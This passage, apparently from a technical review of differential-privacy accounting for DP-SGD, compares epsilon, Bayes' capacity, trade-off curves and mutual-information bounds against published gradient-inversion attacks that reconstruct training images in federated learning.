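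That attack is also weak. Its SSIM was only about 0.23 even with no protection. Its errors are hard to interpret too. Some of the MSEs are above 1, which is impossible for pixels between 0 and 1, so the images must be on another scale. If Biswas and colleagues normalised the pixels in the usual way, to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a blank image of average brightness would have an error of about 1, or perhaps 2 on the cropped digits. Every protected MNIST reconstruction in the table has an error above 2.6, which would be worse than the blank image.

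An attacker trying to minimise squared error would therefore do better by ignoring the update and submitting a blank image. The differences in MSE partly reflect how badly the search fails, so they don't directly measure how much an attacker learns. For example, clipping alone nearly doubled the MSE on MNIST, but SSIM rose slightly and the digits stayed easy to recognise.

### Whether capacity predicts the error better

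Biswas and colleagues plotted the error against ε and then against Bayes' capacity. The two mechanisms had very different errors at the same ε. They report that errors were similar when capacities were similar, and that a lower capacity went with a higher error regardless of the mechanism. They conclude that capacity is the better guide to reconstruction and recommend using it alongside ε when choosing between mechanisms.

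Within one mechanism, ε and capacity always put the settings in the same order, because both rise as the noise falls. Biswas and colleagues criticize ε because it rose from 0.49 to 173 under VMF noise while the error barely changed. But the log capacity rose from 75 to 491 nats over the same settings, so the same criticism applies to capacity. Only comparisons between mechanisms can show which measure is better.

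These results depend on whether the Gaussian capacity includes the batch size L, which the published formula omits. The table shows the results with and without L. Both versions leave out the formula's extra factor of 2 and assume the gradient is clipped as one vector.

| Setting | Log capacity without L (nats) | Log capacity for the whole batch (nats) | MNIST MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMF, κ = 75 | 75 | 75 | 4.396 |
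| VMF, κ = 500 | 491 | 491 | 4.311 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.23 | 95 | 9,860 | 3.923 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.174 | 664 | 32,200 | 2.822 |

Capacity computed without L correctly predicts less leakage from VMF noise in both pairs with the same published ε. But it also predicts far more leakage from VMF noise at κ = 500 than from Gaussian noise at σ = 1.23, and ε puts that pair in the same order, although the attack did worse against the VMF noise.

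With L included, capacity puts all four settings in the right order. This supports Biswas and colleagues' preference for it and makes sense, because their attack targets the whole batch and this version of capacity measures leakage about the whole batch. But the support is limited because the highest VMF value is about a twentieth of the lowest Gaussian one, so the experiments can't test whether settings with similar capacities have similar errors. The angle by which the noise turns the gradient also predicts this order. The experiments used one small network, two kinds of noise and one effective attack, so they don't show which explanation would apply in other settings.

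### Matching accuracy instead of ε

A data holder usually wants the best protection at an acceptable accuracy, so comparing mechanisms at equal accuracy is more useful than comparing them at equal ε. Biswas and colleagues write in their conclusion that VMF noise still gave better protection when they matched accuracy. They don't say which runs they matched, but their appendix reports results for several batch sizes.

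At batches of 128, no match is possible. Across the settings in those tables, the most accurate VMF network classified 75.4% of MNIST images correctly and the least accurate Gaussian one 86.6%. The closest match is at batches of 16:

| Noise | MNIST accuracy | MNIST MSE | MNIST SSIM | Fashion accuracy | Fashion MSE | Fashion SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1.23 | 68.5% | 3.850 | 0.089 | 57.2% | 2.801 | 0.013 |
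| VMF, κ = 400 | 66.9% | 4.037 | 0.031 | 56.1% | 2.760 | 0.011 |

On MNIST, VMF noise protects better by both measures, but accuracy is about one and a half percentage points lower. On Fashion-MNIST, VMF noise does better by one measure and worse by the other, and both differences are tiny. The advantage of VMF noise is therefore much smaller at matched accuracy than at high values of ε, and these figures support the claim only for MNIST.

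### The same noise and the same guarantee

Hayes and colleagues avoided having to compare two kinds of noise. In their experiment with ten candidate digits, they varied the sampling rate q from 0.01 to 0.99 and adjusted σ each time to keep the 100-step run at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The network had 7,960 parameters and trained on 1,000 digits with a clipping norm of 1.

With ε and δ unchanged, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time at the lowest sampling rate and 32% at the highest. Blind guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so the attacker's gain from seeing the updates more than quadrupled. The pattern was the same with 2 and with 100 candidates, and the differences were largest at high values of ε.

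The reason is again that rare outcomes determine ε when δ is tiny, while this attacker's success depends on common ones. When q is close to 1, the target is in nearly every step, and the whole run is almost equivalent to one Gaussian step with a shift of √T/σ. Meeting the guarantee of ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ then requires a shift of about 0.92 standard deviations, or σ ≈ 10.8. This guarantee touches the trade-off curve at a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. An attacker with ten candidates has a false-alarm rate of 10%, where the same curve allows a success rate of 36%.

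At q = 0.01, the noise is much lower (σ ≈ 0.6). In 37% of runs, the target is in none of the 100 batches, so the updates reveal nothing about it. When it is in a batch, its gradient can shift that step by 1.7 standard deviations, but the attacker doesn't know which step to look at. Occasionally the target enters several batches or the noise happens to expose it clearly. Those rare runs determine ε, so a typical run has to leak less to keep the total at ε = 4.

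The clipping norm c can also change the risk without changing ε. With c = 0.1, every gradient reached the clipping norm and the attack came close to the bound. With c = 1, the average gradient length fell from 0.9 at ε = 1 to 0.5 at ε = 40, and the attack ended up further from the bound. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the risk is actually lower in this case, rather than the attack failing. Their comparison of sampling rates also used c = 1, so short gradients may explain some of the gap between attack and bound there.

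Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, measured how much extra risk a data holder accepts by switching between settings that share an (ε, δ) pair. They calculated the lowest error rate an attacker could achieve under each setting when deciding whether a known record was used. The excess risk is the largest drop in that error rate over all prior beliefs about whether the record was used. Across Hayes and colleagues' settings, this excess rose from 0 to 0.12 as q and σ increased, and the limit on reconstruction rose almost linearly with it, by about 15 percentage points.

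This matters in practice because large batches use computing hardware efficiently, and users often raise σ along with the batch size to keep ε constant. Kaissis and colleagues also examined seven training runs on small colour photographs, all with ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the same sampling rate, but with different values of σ and numbers of steps. Accuracy peaked at σ = 3, while the excess risk compared with the run at σ = 2 kept rising as σ increased, so raising σ beyond 3 worsened both accuracy and privacy under the same reported guarantee.

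### What a full trade-off curve would explain

In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, the full curve accounts for most of the discrepancy. The settings at q = 0.01 and q = 0.99 have different curves that meet at one (ε, δ) pair, and at b = 10% these curves limit the attacker's success to about 20% and 35%. The attack falls three to five percentage points short of these limits because of factors the curve doesn't include, such as imperfect use of the updates and gradients shorter than c.

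Matching the whole privacy curve instead of one point on it would not have removed the gap in reconstruction error that Biswas and colleagues found between VMF and Gaussian noise. In a network this large, the worst-case curve for one step of VMF noise is almost exactly the Gaussian curve with σ = √p/(2κ), so κ ≈ 336 matches the whole curve at σ = 0.174. With the same sampling rate and number of steps, the curves for the full run match as well. The nearest setting they tested, κ = 350, had an MNIST error of 4.340, against 2.822 for Gaussian noise. On Fashion-MNIST the errors were 2.906 and 1.833. The errors differ because the curve describes how well an attacker can detect one record in the worst case, while the errors measure reconstruction of a whole batch in an ordinary case.

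Reconstruction risk can depend on the data even when the mechanism and its trade-off curve stay the same. For Gaussian noise, the privacy budget ρ determines the entire trade-off curve. Experiments on photographs at several resolutions in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* confirmed that larger images need a larger ρ for the same reconstruction error. A curve that allows a good reconstruction of a small image may therefore protect the same image at twice the height and width.

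Data holders rarely publish the full curve, even where it would answer the question. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) says that researchers keep reporting a single (ε, δ) pair because reporting the whole curve is impractical. One compromise is to report the shift of a Gaussian curve that lies nowhere above the real one, which avoids understating an attacker's power. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) warns that this summary can be loose when the mechanism isn't Gaussian.

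Hayes and colleagues' setting at q = 0.01 is such a case. Any valid Gaussian summary must cover the rare outcomes behind ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which requires a shift of at least 0.92. The resulting limit on reconstruction would be at least 36%, compared with 20% from the real curve. The summary would also hide the difference between small and large batches seen in the experiment.

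## Which bound says most about a single update

The trade-off curve usually gives the tightest upper bound on an attacker's chance of identifying one secret record when the network has thousands of parameters. Bayes' capacity can give a tighter bound for very small models and for whole batches. Mutual information is most useful when the attacker wants a low average error instead of an exact match.

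### The same release under each bound

This example uses one DP-SGD step with σ = 1 in the network with 13,700 parameters. The attacker knows every other record in the batch, knows that the target record was included, and has 1,000 equally likely candidates for it, so b is 0.1%.

If the possible gradients fill the whole ball of radius c, capacity sets no limit, because b times 5 × 10⁵⁰ is far above 1. As before, the trade-off curve limits success to 1.8%, and Fano's inequality with half a nat of leakage limits it to 13%. The short form of Fano's inequality gives a looser limit of 17%.

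Fano's limit is never lower than the trade-off limit when both come from comparing the update with pure noise. Suppose an attack names the target with probability s when given the update and probability b when given only noise. Then the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that lands heads with probability b is at most the KL divergence between the update and the noise. For equally likely candidates, Fano's inequality is this same condition. The highest success rate on the trade-off curve also satisfies it, so that rate can't exceed Fano's limit.

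The limit from Fano's inequality can be lower than the trade-off limit if the data holder knows more about the candidates' gradients. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) shows that the information in the update is at most the variance of the noise-free release divided by twice the noise variance. Suppose ten of the 1,000 candidates have perpendicular gradients of length c and the rest have gradients of zero. The variance is then about 0.01c², the update carries at most 0.005 nats, and Fano's inequality limits success to 0.56%. The trade-off limit stays at 1.8% because it has to hold even if every candidate has a gradient of length c.

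With a single parameter, the capacity is 1.80 and gives the lowest limit on attack success, 0.18%, whereas the trade-off limit is still 1.8%. If the 1,000 candidate gradients are evenly spaced between −c and c, the best attack succeeds almost exactly 0.18% of the time. The trade-off limit is ten times too high because it compares each candidate with pure noise and doesn't account for how hard neighbouring candidates are to tell apart.

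Mutual information depends much less on the number of parameters than the log capacity does. A formula by Pensia, Jog and Loh, which Issa, Esposito and Gastpar quote, limits mutual information to (p/2) log(1 + 1/(pσ²)) nats for one step with p parameters. At σ = 1, this limit rises from 0.35 nats for one parameter to 0.50 for 13,700, while the log capacity rises from 0.59 to 116.8.

At the other extreme, suppose the attacker thinks every 16 × 16 image with 256 brightness levels is equally likely. The chance of guessing the image before seeing the update is then 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸. In the large network, capacity allows the update to multiply this chance by about 2¹⁶⁸, and the trade-off curve allows it to multiply the chance by about 2⁷⁶. Fano's inequality allows a success rate of 0.035%, because a release that publishes the image once in 2,800 runs also carries half a nat of information about it.

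| Attacker's prior | Possible gradients | Capacity limit | Trade-off limit | Fano limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates | Full ball, p = 13,700 | None | 1.8% | 13% |
| 1,000 candidates | One clipped number | 0.18% | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| All 16 × 16 images | Full ball, p = 13,700 | 2⁻¹⁸⁸⁰ | 2⁻¹⁹⁷² | 0.035% |
| All 16 × 16 images | Rank-one layers, p = 13,700 | 2⁻²⁰⁰⁹ | 2⁻¹⁹⁷² | 0.035% |

The last row uses the fact that one record's gradient has rank one in each layer of this network, which limits the log capacity to 27 nats, or 39 bits. Capacity then gives a tighter limit than the trade-off curve. All the limits in a row hold at once, so a data holder can use the lowest.

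### Where capacity becomes tighter

We can find the crossover by comparing the factors by which the two bounds let an attacker's chance grow. Write ρ for 1/σ. When the gradients fill the ball, the logarithm of the capacity is about ρ√p − ρ²/4. For a very unlikely secret, Φ⁻¹(b) is about −√(2 ln(1/b)), and the logarithm of the trade-off factor is about

ρ√(2 ln(1/b)) − ρ²/2.

If ρ is small compared with both square roots, the ρ² terms matter little. Dropping them and cancelling ρ leaves a simple rule. Capacity is tighter when

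ln(1/b) > p/2.

This condition does not depend on the noise level. With 13,700 parameters, the full-ball capacity gives the tighter bound only if ln(1/b) exceeds about 6,850 nats, or 9,900 bits. A 16 × 16 image with 256 brightness levels has only 2,048 bits, so the full-ball capacity is never the tighter bound for a single image in this network, whatever the prior.

Capacity gives a limit once the secret's likeliest value has a probability below 2⁻¹⁶⁸, which means the secret has more than 168 bits of min-entropy. The trade-off curve gives a lower limit between 168 and 9,900 bits, and capacity gives the lower one above that.

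The rule is rough for small models. With 1,000 candidates, it gives a crossover at 14 parameters, but the exact formulas at σ = 1 give one between 10 and 11. With one parameter, the capacity bound is tighter when b is below about 45%.

Restricting the gradients moves the crossover much further. With the rank-one limit of 27 nats, the capacity bound becomes tighter once the secret has about 550 bits, or roughly two bits per pixel. A secret drawn from a realistic prior may not have that many bits, because b is the probability of the most likely image. A collection with one very common image, such as a blank scan, has a high b even if most of its images are hard to guess.

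### What "worst case" means

The worst prior depends on whether we measure the factor by which the attacker's chance of success grows or the chance itself. With one parameter and σ = 1, an attacker with 1,000 evenly spaced candidates becomes 1.80 times as likely to succeed, but still succeeds only 0.18% of the time. The factor is smaller, 1.68, for an attacker choosing between gradients of −c and c, who succeeds 84% of the time. Capacity bounds the factor under its worst prior. To limit the chance itself without choosing b, a data holder needs the largest gap on the trade-off curve, which is 38 percentage points at σ = 1.

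The trade-off curve applies to every possible target and every possible set of other records, so it covers even the most exposed person. If an attack would name a particular person's record 0.1% of the time from noise alone, it names that record at most 1.8% of the time when the record is the target. Kulynych and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds against an attacker who planted the other records. The mutual-information bounds cover only the average over the population.

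Assuming that the attacker knows the other records can also lower b, even though this attacker has more information. Kulynych and colleagues contrast this attacker with one who knows only the distribution the dataset came from. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people and the attacker writes a description that fits one person in 1,000. Before any release, the description has a 37% chance of fitting exactly one member of the dataset. If the attacker knows 999 of the records and the description must fit the remaining one and none of the others, the chance of success is only 0.1%. The two values of b measure success at different tasks, so a data holder can't use one in a bound for the other.

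A worst case over goals concerns what the attacker wants. For the earlier image of 256 random black-and-white pixels, guessing grey gives a mean squared error of 0.25. In the network with 13,700 parameters at σ = 1, capacity doesn't rule out an error of zero. If the attacker's score is 1 minus the squared error, b is 0.75 and the trade-off curve guarantees only that the error is at least 0.047.

Mutual information gives a much stronger guarantee. Because the pixels are independent, the amounts of information the update reveals about each one add up to at most half a nat. Reducing the squared error of a black-or-white pixel by v takes at least 2v nats, so the reductions across all 256 pixels add up to at most 0.25, and the mean squared error stays above 0.249.

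The trade-off curve comes close to the information bound if the data holder uses an error threshold. For a threshold of 0.24, a blind guess has an error below it at most about once in 1,000 attempts. The curve then limits an attacker who sees the update to about a 1.8% chance of an error that small, so the attacker's average error is at least about 0.236. The information bound does not require the data holder to choose a threshold or calculate b, the best chance that a blind guess has an error below it.

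### Random sampling

Now suppose the target enters the batch with probability q and the attacker doesn't know whether it did. Each row of the channel becomes a mixture of pure noise, with weight 1 − q, and the old row, with weight q. The noise part is the same in every row, so it adds 1 − q to the capacity, and the old rows add q times their capacity C. The new capacity is

1 − q + qC.

The trade-off factor changes in the same way, from F to 1 − q + qF. Random sampling therefore never changes which of the two bounds is tighter.

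With one parameter and q = 0.01, the capacity falls from 1.80 to 1.008, which limits an attacker with 1,000 candidates to a 0.101% chance of success. The trade-off bound limits the same attacker to 0.12%. In the large network, the full-ball capacity falls only from 5 × 10⁵⁰ to 5 × 10⁴⁸, so it still sets no limit for this attacker.

Bourne and Allison's limit on mutual information falls much faster, roughly in proportion to q² when q is small. With σ = 1, lowering q to 0.01 reduces the limit from 0.5 nats to about 0.00008, a factor of nearly 6,000. Fano's inequality then gives a limit of 0.14%, close to the trade-off limit.

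### Further updates

An attacker who watches training sees more than one update. The bounds on log capacity and mutual information add up across steps, whereas the shift in the trade-off curve grows only as √T if the target takes part in all T steps.

Adding log capacities across updates allows for the possibility that a record's gradient is completely different at every step. If the gradient stays the same, an attacker can average the T updates, so they are equivalent to one update with the noise divided by √T. Mourtada's corresponding rule for capacity is to enlarge the set of possible gradients by a factor of √T. This rule is exact when a server requests the gradient of the same record at the same parameters several times, with new noise each time.

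For a single clipped number, σ = 1 and 1,000 candidates, the limits on success are:

| Updates | Capacity, gradient may change | Capacity, same gradient | Trade-off curve | Fano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 0.26% | 14% | 29% |
| 16 | None | 0.42% | 82% | 86% |

The trade-off and Fano limits hold whether or not the gradient changes. The capacity bound therefore keeps its advantage if the gradient repeats, but loses it by the sixteenth update if the gradient can vary freely.

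For the full ball with 13,700 parameters, 100 updates have a log capacity of about 1,145 nats if the gradient stays the same and about 11,700 if it may change. In ordinary training the log capacity may lie between these figures, since a record's gradients at successive steps are often similar. But a data holder who can't prove that similarity has to use the larger figure. The crossover then moves to ln(1/b) > Tp/2, from ln(1/b) > p/2 for a repeated gradient.

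Sampling slows this growth. With one parameter, σ = 1 and q = 0.01, capacity limits success over 100 steps to 0.22%, even if the gradient can change. Fano's inequality gives a limit of 0.74%. The trade-off limit has no simple formula here, but it can't be higher than Fano's.

The addition rule that Issa and colleagues prove for log capacities also covers information from outside training, such as an older photograph of the target, if the noise in the photograph is independent of the noise in the update. A data holder can therefore limit what the update adds without knowing anything about the photograph.

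### The case for capacity when the whole batch is secret

Biswas and colleagues prefer capacity partly because it remains valid when their assumptions about the attacker are wrong, since the same factor applies to every prior and every error threshold.

The full-ball capacity has its clearest numerical advantage when the attacker knows none of the records. For a batch of 128 images with σ = 1.23 and a uniform prior over all 16 × 16 images, it limits the increase in the logarithm of the attacker's chance of identifying the batch to about 9,860 nats, while the trade-off curve for the whole batch limits it to about 57,300. As with a single clipped number, the prior is so spread out that the possible gradients crowd together, and the trade-off curve does not account for how hard this makes them to tell apart.

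A fair comparison has to include applying the trade-off curve to smaller groups of records within the batch. An attacker who identifies the whole batch has identified every record in it, so a limit for any smaller group also limits success on the batch, even if the attacker knows everything outside that group. With 1,000 candidates for each image, the capacity bound sets no limit, but the trade-off curve for a group of five images limits the attacker's chance of identifying the whole batch to about 0.005%.

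The full-ball capacity gives a tighter limit than any choice of group size once each image has more than about 130 bits, meaning its most likely version has a probability below 2⁻¹³⁰. This assumes the images are independent and equally hard to guess. Using the rank-one structure of each record's gradient reduces the requirement to about 33 bits per image. A fuller description of the gradients a network can produce would reduce it further and also lower the capacity limit for single records. Biswas and colleagues' formula omits this structure, so it is easy to apply to any network but misses most of what could be learned from capacity about a particular one.

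## What attacks recover from noisy gradients

In the recent study that most closely follows DP-SGD's procedure, attacks stopped producing recognisable images once σ passed about 0.005. The bounds allow complete recovery at that noise level, so the attack results are consistent with them. At σ = 1 the bounds still allow some success, but attacks that rebuild an image from scratch fail at about a hundredth of that noise. Whether the bounds are loose or the attacks are weak depends partly on how much a gradient reveals without noise.

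### Whether a noiseless gradient determines its batch

Biswas and colleagues assume that different batches always have different average gradients. Taken literally, this is false, because reordering a batch doesn't change its average gradient, and 128 images can be ordered in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways. An attacker rarely cares about the order, so the useful question is whether the gradient determines which images were in the batch.

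Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 99.7% of the images in batches of 64 and 94.7% in batches of 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their attack subtracts each recovered image from the gradient to expose others. The attacker was passive and saw a single FedSGD update. The attack requires a network that begins with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU and trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They tested it on a two-layer network with 1,000 first-layer neurons and random, untrained weights, using 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps rounding errors far smaller than the usual 32-bit arithmetic does.

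Recovery drops sharply beyond that size, to 17.5% for batches of 256. For handwritten digits, it was 48% for batches of 64 and 1.7% for batches of 128. The attack starts with images that are the only ones in the batch to activate some neuron, and these tend to be unusual, such as very dark photographs. In one batch of 256, it recovered 61 images over five passes and then stopped because every remaining usable neuron mixed at least two unknown images. The gradient may still determine the other 195, so these percentages are lower limits on what it reveals.

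Biswas and colleagues' network, however, has only 50 first-layer neurons and no biases. Even with biases, the attack could recover at most 50 of the 128 images, because each neuron yields at most one. The one-to-one assumption therefore looks realistic for a wide network with a fully connected first layer, but remains untested for theirs.

Gradients from other networks reveal less. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna et al., 2026) attacked vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process the patches together. The clients trained them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes most of the original weights and trains small added matrices, so each client releases far fewer numbers. Searches from different starting points ended at different images, some with patches in the wrong places, whose gradients were nearly identical. The gradients still differ slightly,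 so the assumption may hold even here, but a small amount of noise is enough to hide the difference.

The server's operator can change this by choosing a different design before training starts. When Badiya and colleagues added trainable position parameters throughout the network, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of their reconstructions rose from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels. PSNR measures mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, so a rise of 10 decibels means one tenth of the error.

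*Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that reconstruction error differed greatly between networks. The attack reconstructed a single face from its noiseless gradient with a mean squared error of 0.00008 on a small convolutional network and 0.095 on ResNet18, a deeper one. The paper attributes this difference to how strongly the gradient responds to changes in the image, which it measured as 0.17 for ResNet18 and between 8.7 and 52.7 for five other networks. Among those five, however, a stronger response did not consistently mean a better reconstruction.

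The exact recoveries from fully connected layers contradict their further suggestion that exact recovery is impossible even without noise. The theorem behind that suggestion concerns the error of an approximation inside their own attack, so it does not limit every attacker.

### Reconstructions that certify themselves

In most attacks, the attacker can't tell a correct reconstruction from a false one. Diana and colleagues point out that the usual quality scores compare a reconstruction with the original, which a real attacker doesn't have. People can often spot a badly reconstructed photograph, but an incorrect record of someone's age, income and working hours can look as plausible as the right one.

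One attack assumes a malicious server, which sets the first-layer weights so that neurons divide the possible records into parallel slices. An algebraic test shows whether a slice contains exactly one record. If it does, the server can recover that record exactly and know that it is correct. The attack needs a fully connected first layer with ReLU, known ranges for the input features, and clients that compute FedSGD updates on their full batch. It may also need several rounds to separate records that lie close together.

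Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi certify images without changing the model. The attacker uses a copy of the model to calculate the bias gradients each candidate image would produce under every possible label. A genuine image matches the observed gradients under its true label, while a mixture of several images doesn't match under any label.

Both tests rely on exact equalities, which no longer hold once DP-SGD adds noise. An informed attacker could instead use a statistical test that projects the noisy update onto the candidate's gradient. At σ = 0.005, a true record can shift this projection by 200 standard deviations, so the attacker can be practically certain. At σ = 1, the shift is at most one standard deviation, and a test that accepts half of all true reconstructions also accepts about 16% of wrong ones whose gradients are perpendicular to the true gradient. An attacker who produced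 the right image therefore could not confirm it from that update.

### How much noise an image survives

Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, clip each record's gradient to c = 1 and then add Gaussian noise with Opacus, a library for DP-SGD. Their attack divides weight gradients by bias gradients to get mixtures of the inputs. These mixtures all lie in a space with fewer dimensions than the batch has images, so the search can favour images in or near that space.

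Two other attacks use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Meng and colleagues steer each step towards an image whose gradient matches the observed one. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) instead runs an existing attack and cleans up its output with a diffusion model, combined in the noise tests with a second denoising network. It scores the results with DreamSim, a measure of perceived difference based on human judgements, where a lower score means the images look more alike.

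The noise column gives the standard deviation in each coordinate.

| Attack | Network | Batch | Clipping before noise | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouros and Liavas | Fully connected | 32 | c = 1 | 0.0046 | Some images recognisable |
| Bouros and Liavas | VGG-16 | 32 | c = 1 | 0.0026 | Some images recognisable |
| Badiya and colleagues | LoRA vision transformer | 1 | None | 0.01; 0.1 | SSIM 0.31; 0.03 (0.79 without noise) |
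| Carletti and colleagues | VGG-16 | 8 | Not stated | 0.0001; 0.001; 0.01 | DreamSim 0.61; 0.84; 0.84 (0.45 without noise) |
| Meng and colleagues | Small convolutional | 1 | None stated | 0.01; 0.03; 0.1; 0.3 | PSNR 28.0; 24.1; 15.0; 9.0 (41.1 without noise) |

Only Bouros and Liavas's noise levels are directly comparable with DP-SGD's σ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, for an attacker who knows that the target is in the batch, one step has an ε of about 25,000 for the fully connected network and 78,000 for VGG-16, a large convolutional network. Bouros and Liavas acknowledge that the formal guarantees may be weak. They added the noise only when collecting gradients from normally trained models, so the experiment doesn't measure how accurate a model trained with that much noise would be.

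Badiya and colleagues tested noise and clipping separately and together, but when combining them, they added noise before clipping. This order gives no differential privacy guarantee, because an unclipped gradient can be much larger than any fixed amount of noise, and shortening the noisy result doesn't change its direction. If the client had first clipped to the paper's limit of 4, the two noise levels would correspond to σ = 0.0025 and 0.025. Clipping alone barely affected the attack, which reached an SSIM of 0.77.

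The Gaussian noise in Meng and colleagues' experiments carries no privacy guarantee either, because they describe no limit on the gradient's length. Converting their noise level to σ would require such a limit, c. If no gradient were longer than c = 10, for example, noise of 0.1 would correspond to σ = 0.01. Carletti and colleagues call their noise differentially private but give neither a clipping norm nor an ε. With c = 1, their noise levels would equal σ if the client added the noise to the sum of the gradients. If the client added it to the average over eight images, σ would be eight times the noise level.

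Meng and colleagues' theory also doesn't explain why their results worsen with noise. Their lower limit on the error contains a term that they say falls steadily as noise increases. But the term is proportional to e^(−1/(2s²))/s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise, so it rises until s = 1. Every noise level they tested is below 1, and over this range the rising term lowers the limit while the measured error increases.

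The length of the noise vector is a poor guide to how well the noise protects training images. In the VGG-16 experiment at σ = 0.0026, the noise was about 5.6 times as long as the combined clipped gradient, yet some images remained recognisable. Most of the noise points in directions that no image's gradient takes, so an attack that considers only possible images can largely ignore it.

In a fully connected first layer, one record's weight gradient contains a copy of the image x for each neuron i, multiplied by a scalar sᵢ. Clipping keeps ‖s‖ · ‖x‖ at or below c, where s is the vector of these scalars. An attacker who knows s and combines the noisy copies from all neurons is left with noise of standard deviation σc/‖s‖ on each pixel value, which is at least σ‖x‖.

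A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If their root mean square is 0.5, the image has length 28 as a vector. At σ = 0.0046, the remaining noise is then at least 0.13 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which leaves a grainy but recognisable picture. At σ = 1, the noise is at least 28 times the brightness range. These estimates fit the point at which Bouros and Liavas's reconstructions began to fail, although their attacker also had to separate 32 images.

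### Plausible pictures of the wrong thing

A learned image prior is a model of which images are likely, usually a generator trained on a large collection. It helps an attacker because noisy or scrambled images can fit a gradient about as well as realistic ones, and the prior favours the realistic ones. But the prior can also add details that were not in the gradient.

Suppose a noisy update reveals only that a photograph shows a dark-haired person facing left. A face generator fills in the eyes, mouth and skin based on the faces it learned from. The portrait is sharp, convincing and consistent with the update, but the face may belong to nobody in the training data. Badiya and colleagues also found that restricting the search to images a generator can produce did not guarantee a unique answer.

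Even if the update reveals nothing, a generator that samples from the prior still produces a realistic face. Its expected squared error is twice that of the average face, because the target and the generated face vary independently around that average and their variances add. A realistic guess can therefore have a higher squared error than the blurry average while looking much more like a successful attack.

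Cleaning up a reconstruction is further processing of the released update, so it can't add information about the target, only make better use of what the reconstruction already contains. In Carletti and colleagues' tests, cleanup helped when the underlying attack had kept some of the image. The denoising model lowered the DreamSim distance from 0.73 to 0.61 with noise of 0.0001, but only from 0.87 to 0.84 with noise of 0.001, where PSNR got slightly worse.

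### Comparing attacks with a guess from the prior

The reasoning behind reconstruction advantage, which Guerra-Balboa and colleagues proposed, also applies here. An experimenter can run the complete attack, including its prior, on an update computed without the target, then compare the results with those from the original attack to see what the update contributed. A blank or average image is also a useful baseline, but it doesn't show how well the generator reconstructs the target on its own.

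Meng and colleagues call their attack prior-free because it doesn't require a generator trained on images like the target. In the noise tests, however, the generator was trained on faces and the targets were also faces. Without noise, their attack's error was 0.0001, compared with 0.0098 and 0.0179 for two older attacks with learned priors. With noise of 0.1, the three errors were 0.037, 0.043 and 0.039. These errors may be close because the gradient added little and each generator supplied most of the face. Testing the generators alone would show whether that is right, but they don't report such a test.

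At the highest noise level tested, the attack's error was 0.125. A plain grey image would have an error of 0.083 if pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the attack's reconstructions of faces were probably less accurate than the grey image.

In Carletti and colleagues' results, raising the noise from 0.001 to 0.01 left both the DreamSim distance and the PSNR almost unchanged, which suggests that the attack was already recovering almost nothing from the gradient at 0.001. A DreamSim distance of 0.84 is therefore roughly the baseline for an attack with no useful information, and the 0.61 at the lowest noise level reflects a real leak.

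Experimenters can also overstate an attack's success by using the original image to choose which reconstruction to report. Meng and colleagues report scores from the step at which the reconstruction was closest to the target. Under noise, later steps moved away from the target, and a real attacker wouldn't know when to stop. Bouros and Liavas base their noise thresholds partly on the best image in each batch, chosen by its similarity to an original. Picking the best of 32 attempts makes chance resemblances more likely, so the baseline should also be the best of 32 attempts, chosen the same way.

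### Loose bounds or weak attacks

Attacks often recover less than the gradient reveals. Without noise, the reconstruction quality of Meng and colleagues' attack fell from 41.1 decibels for one image to 12.1 for a batch of eight, while the exact method recovered nearly all of 128 images from a different network. Bouros and Liavas improved their results without a more informative gradient by having one version of their attack search for 32 images in a noiseless batch of 16. Its LPIPS distance fell from 0.161 to 0.034, mainly because the extra attempts reduced the number of images missed due to duplicate reconstructions. This score covers only the best 16 reconstructions, but the improvement still shows that the first search missed images the gradient revealed.

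Knowing the labels also helped. For batches of 256 on VGG-16, the internal features recovered by one version of the attack had a cosine similarity to the true features of 0.96 with the labels, compared with 0.61 without them. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a gradient is safe, particularly when the noise is low.

At σ = 0.0046, the trade-off curve allows an attacker to recover a 32 × 32 colour photograph with certainty, even if every possible image is equally likely. Better attacks at this noise level would only come closer to what the bound allows.

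At σ = 1 the gap comes more from what the attacker knows. An attacker with a shortlist can come close to the trade-off limit, but one without a shortlist must work out thousands of pixel values from the same weak signal. Better search can't overcome this, because under Bourne and Allison's bound for faces, the average pixel error from one such step is at least 79% of the error from a blind guess for any method.

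The question is still open between these noise levels. At σ = 0.1, for example, Bourne and Allison's bound for faces doesn't rule out any reconstruction, but their attack fell well short of a perfect one. A tighter bound and a stronger attack are both plausible at that level. The recent image attacks don't settle the question, because most used noise without clipping and none of the papers reports what the attack's prior would have produced alone.
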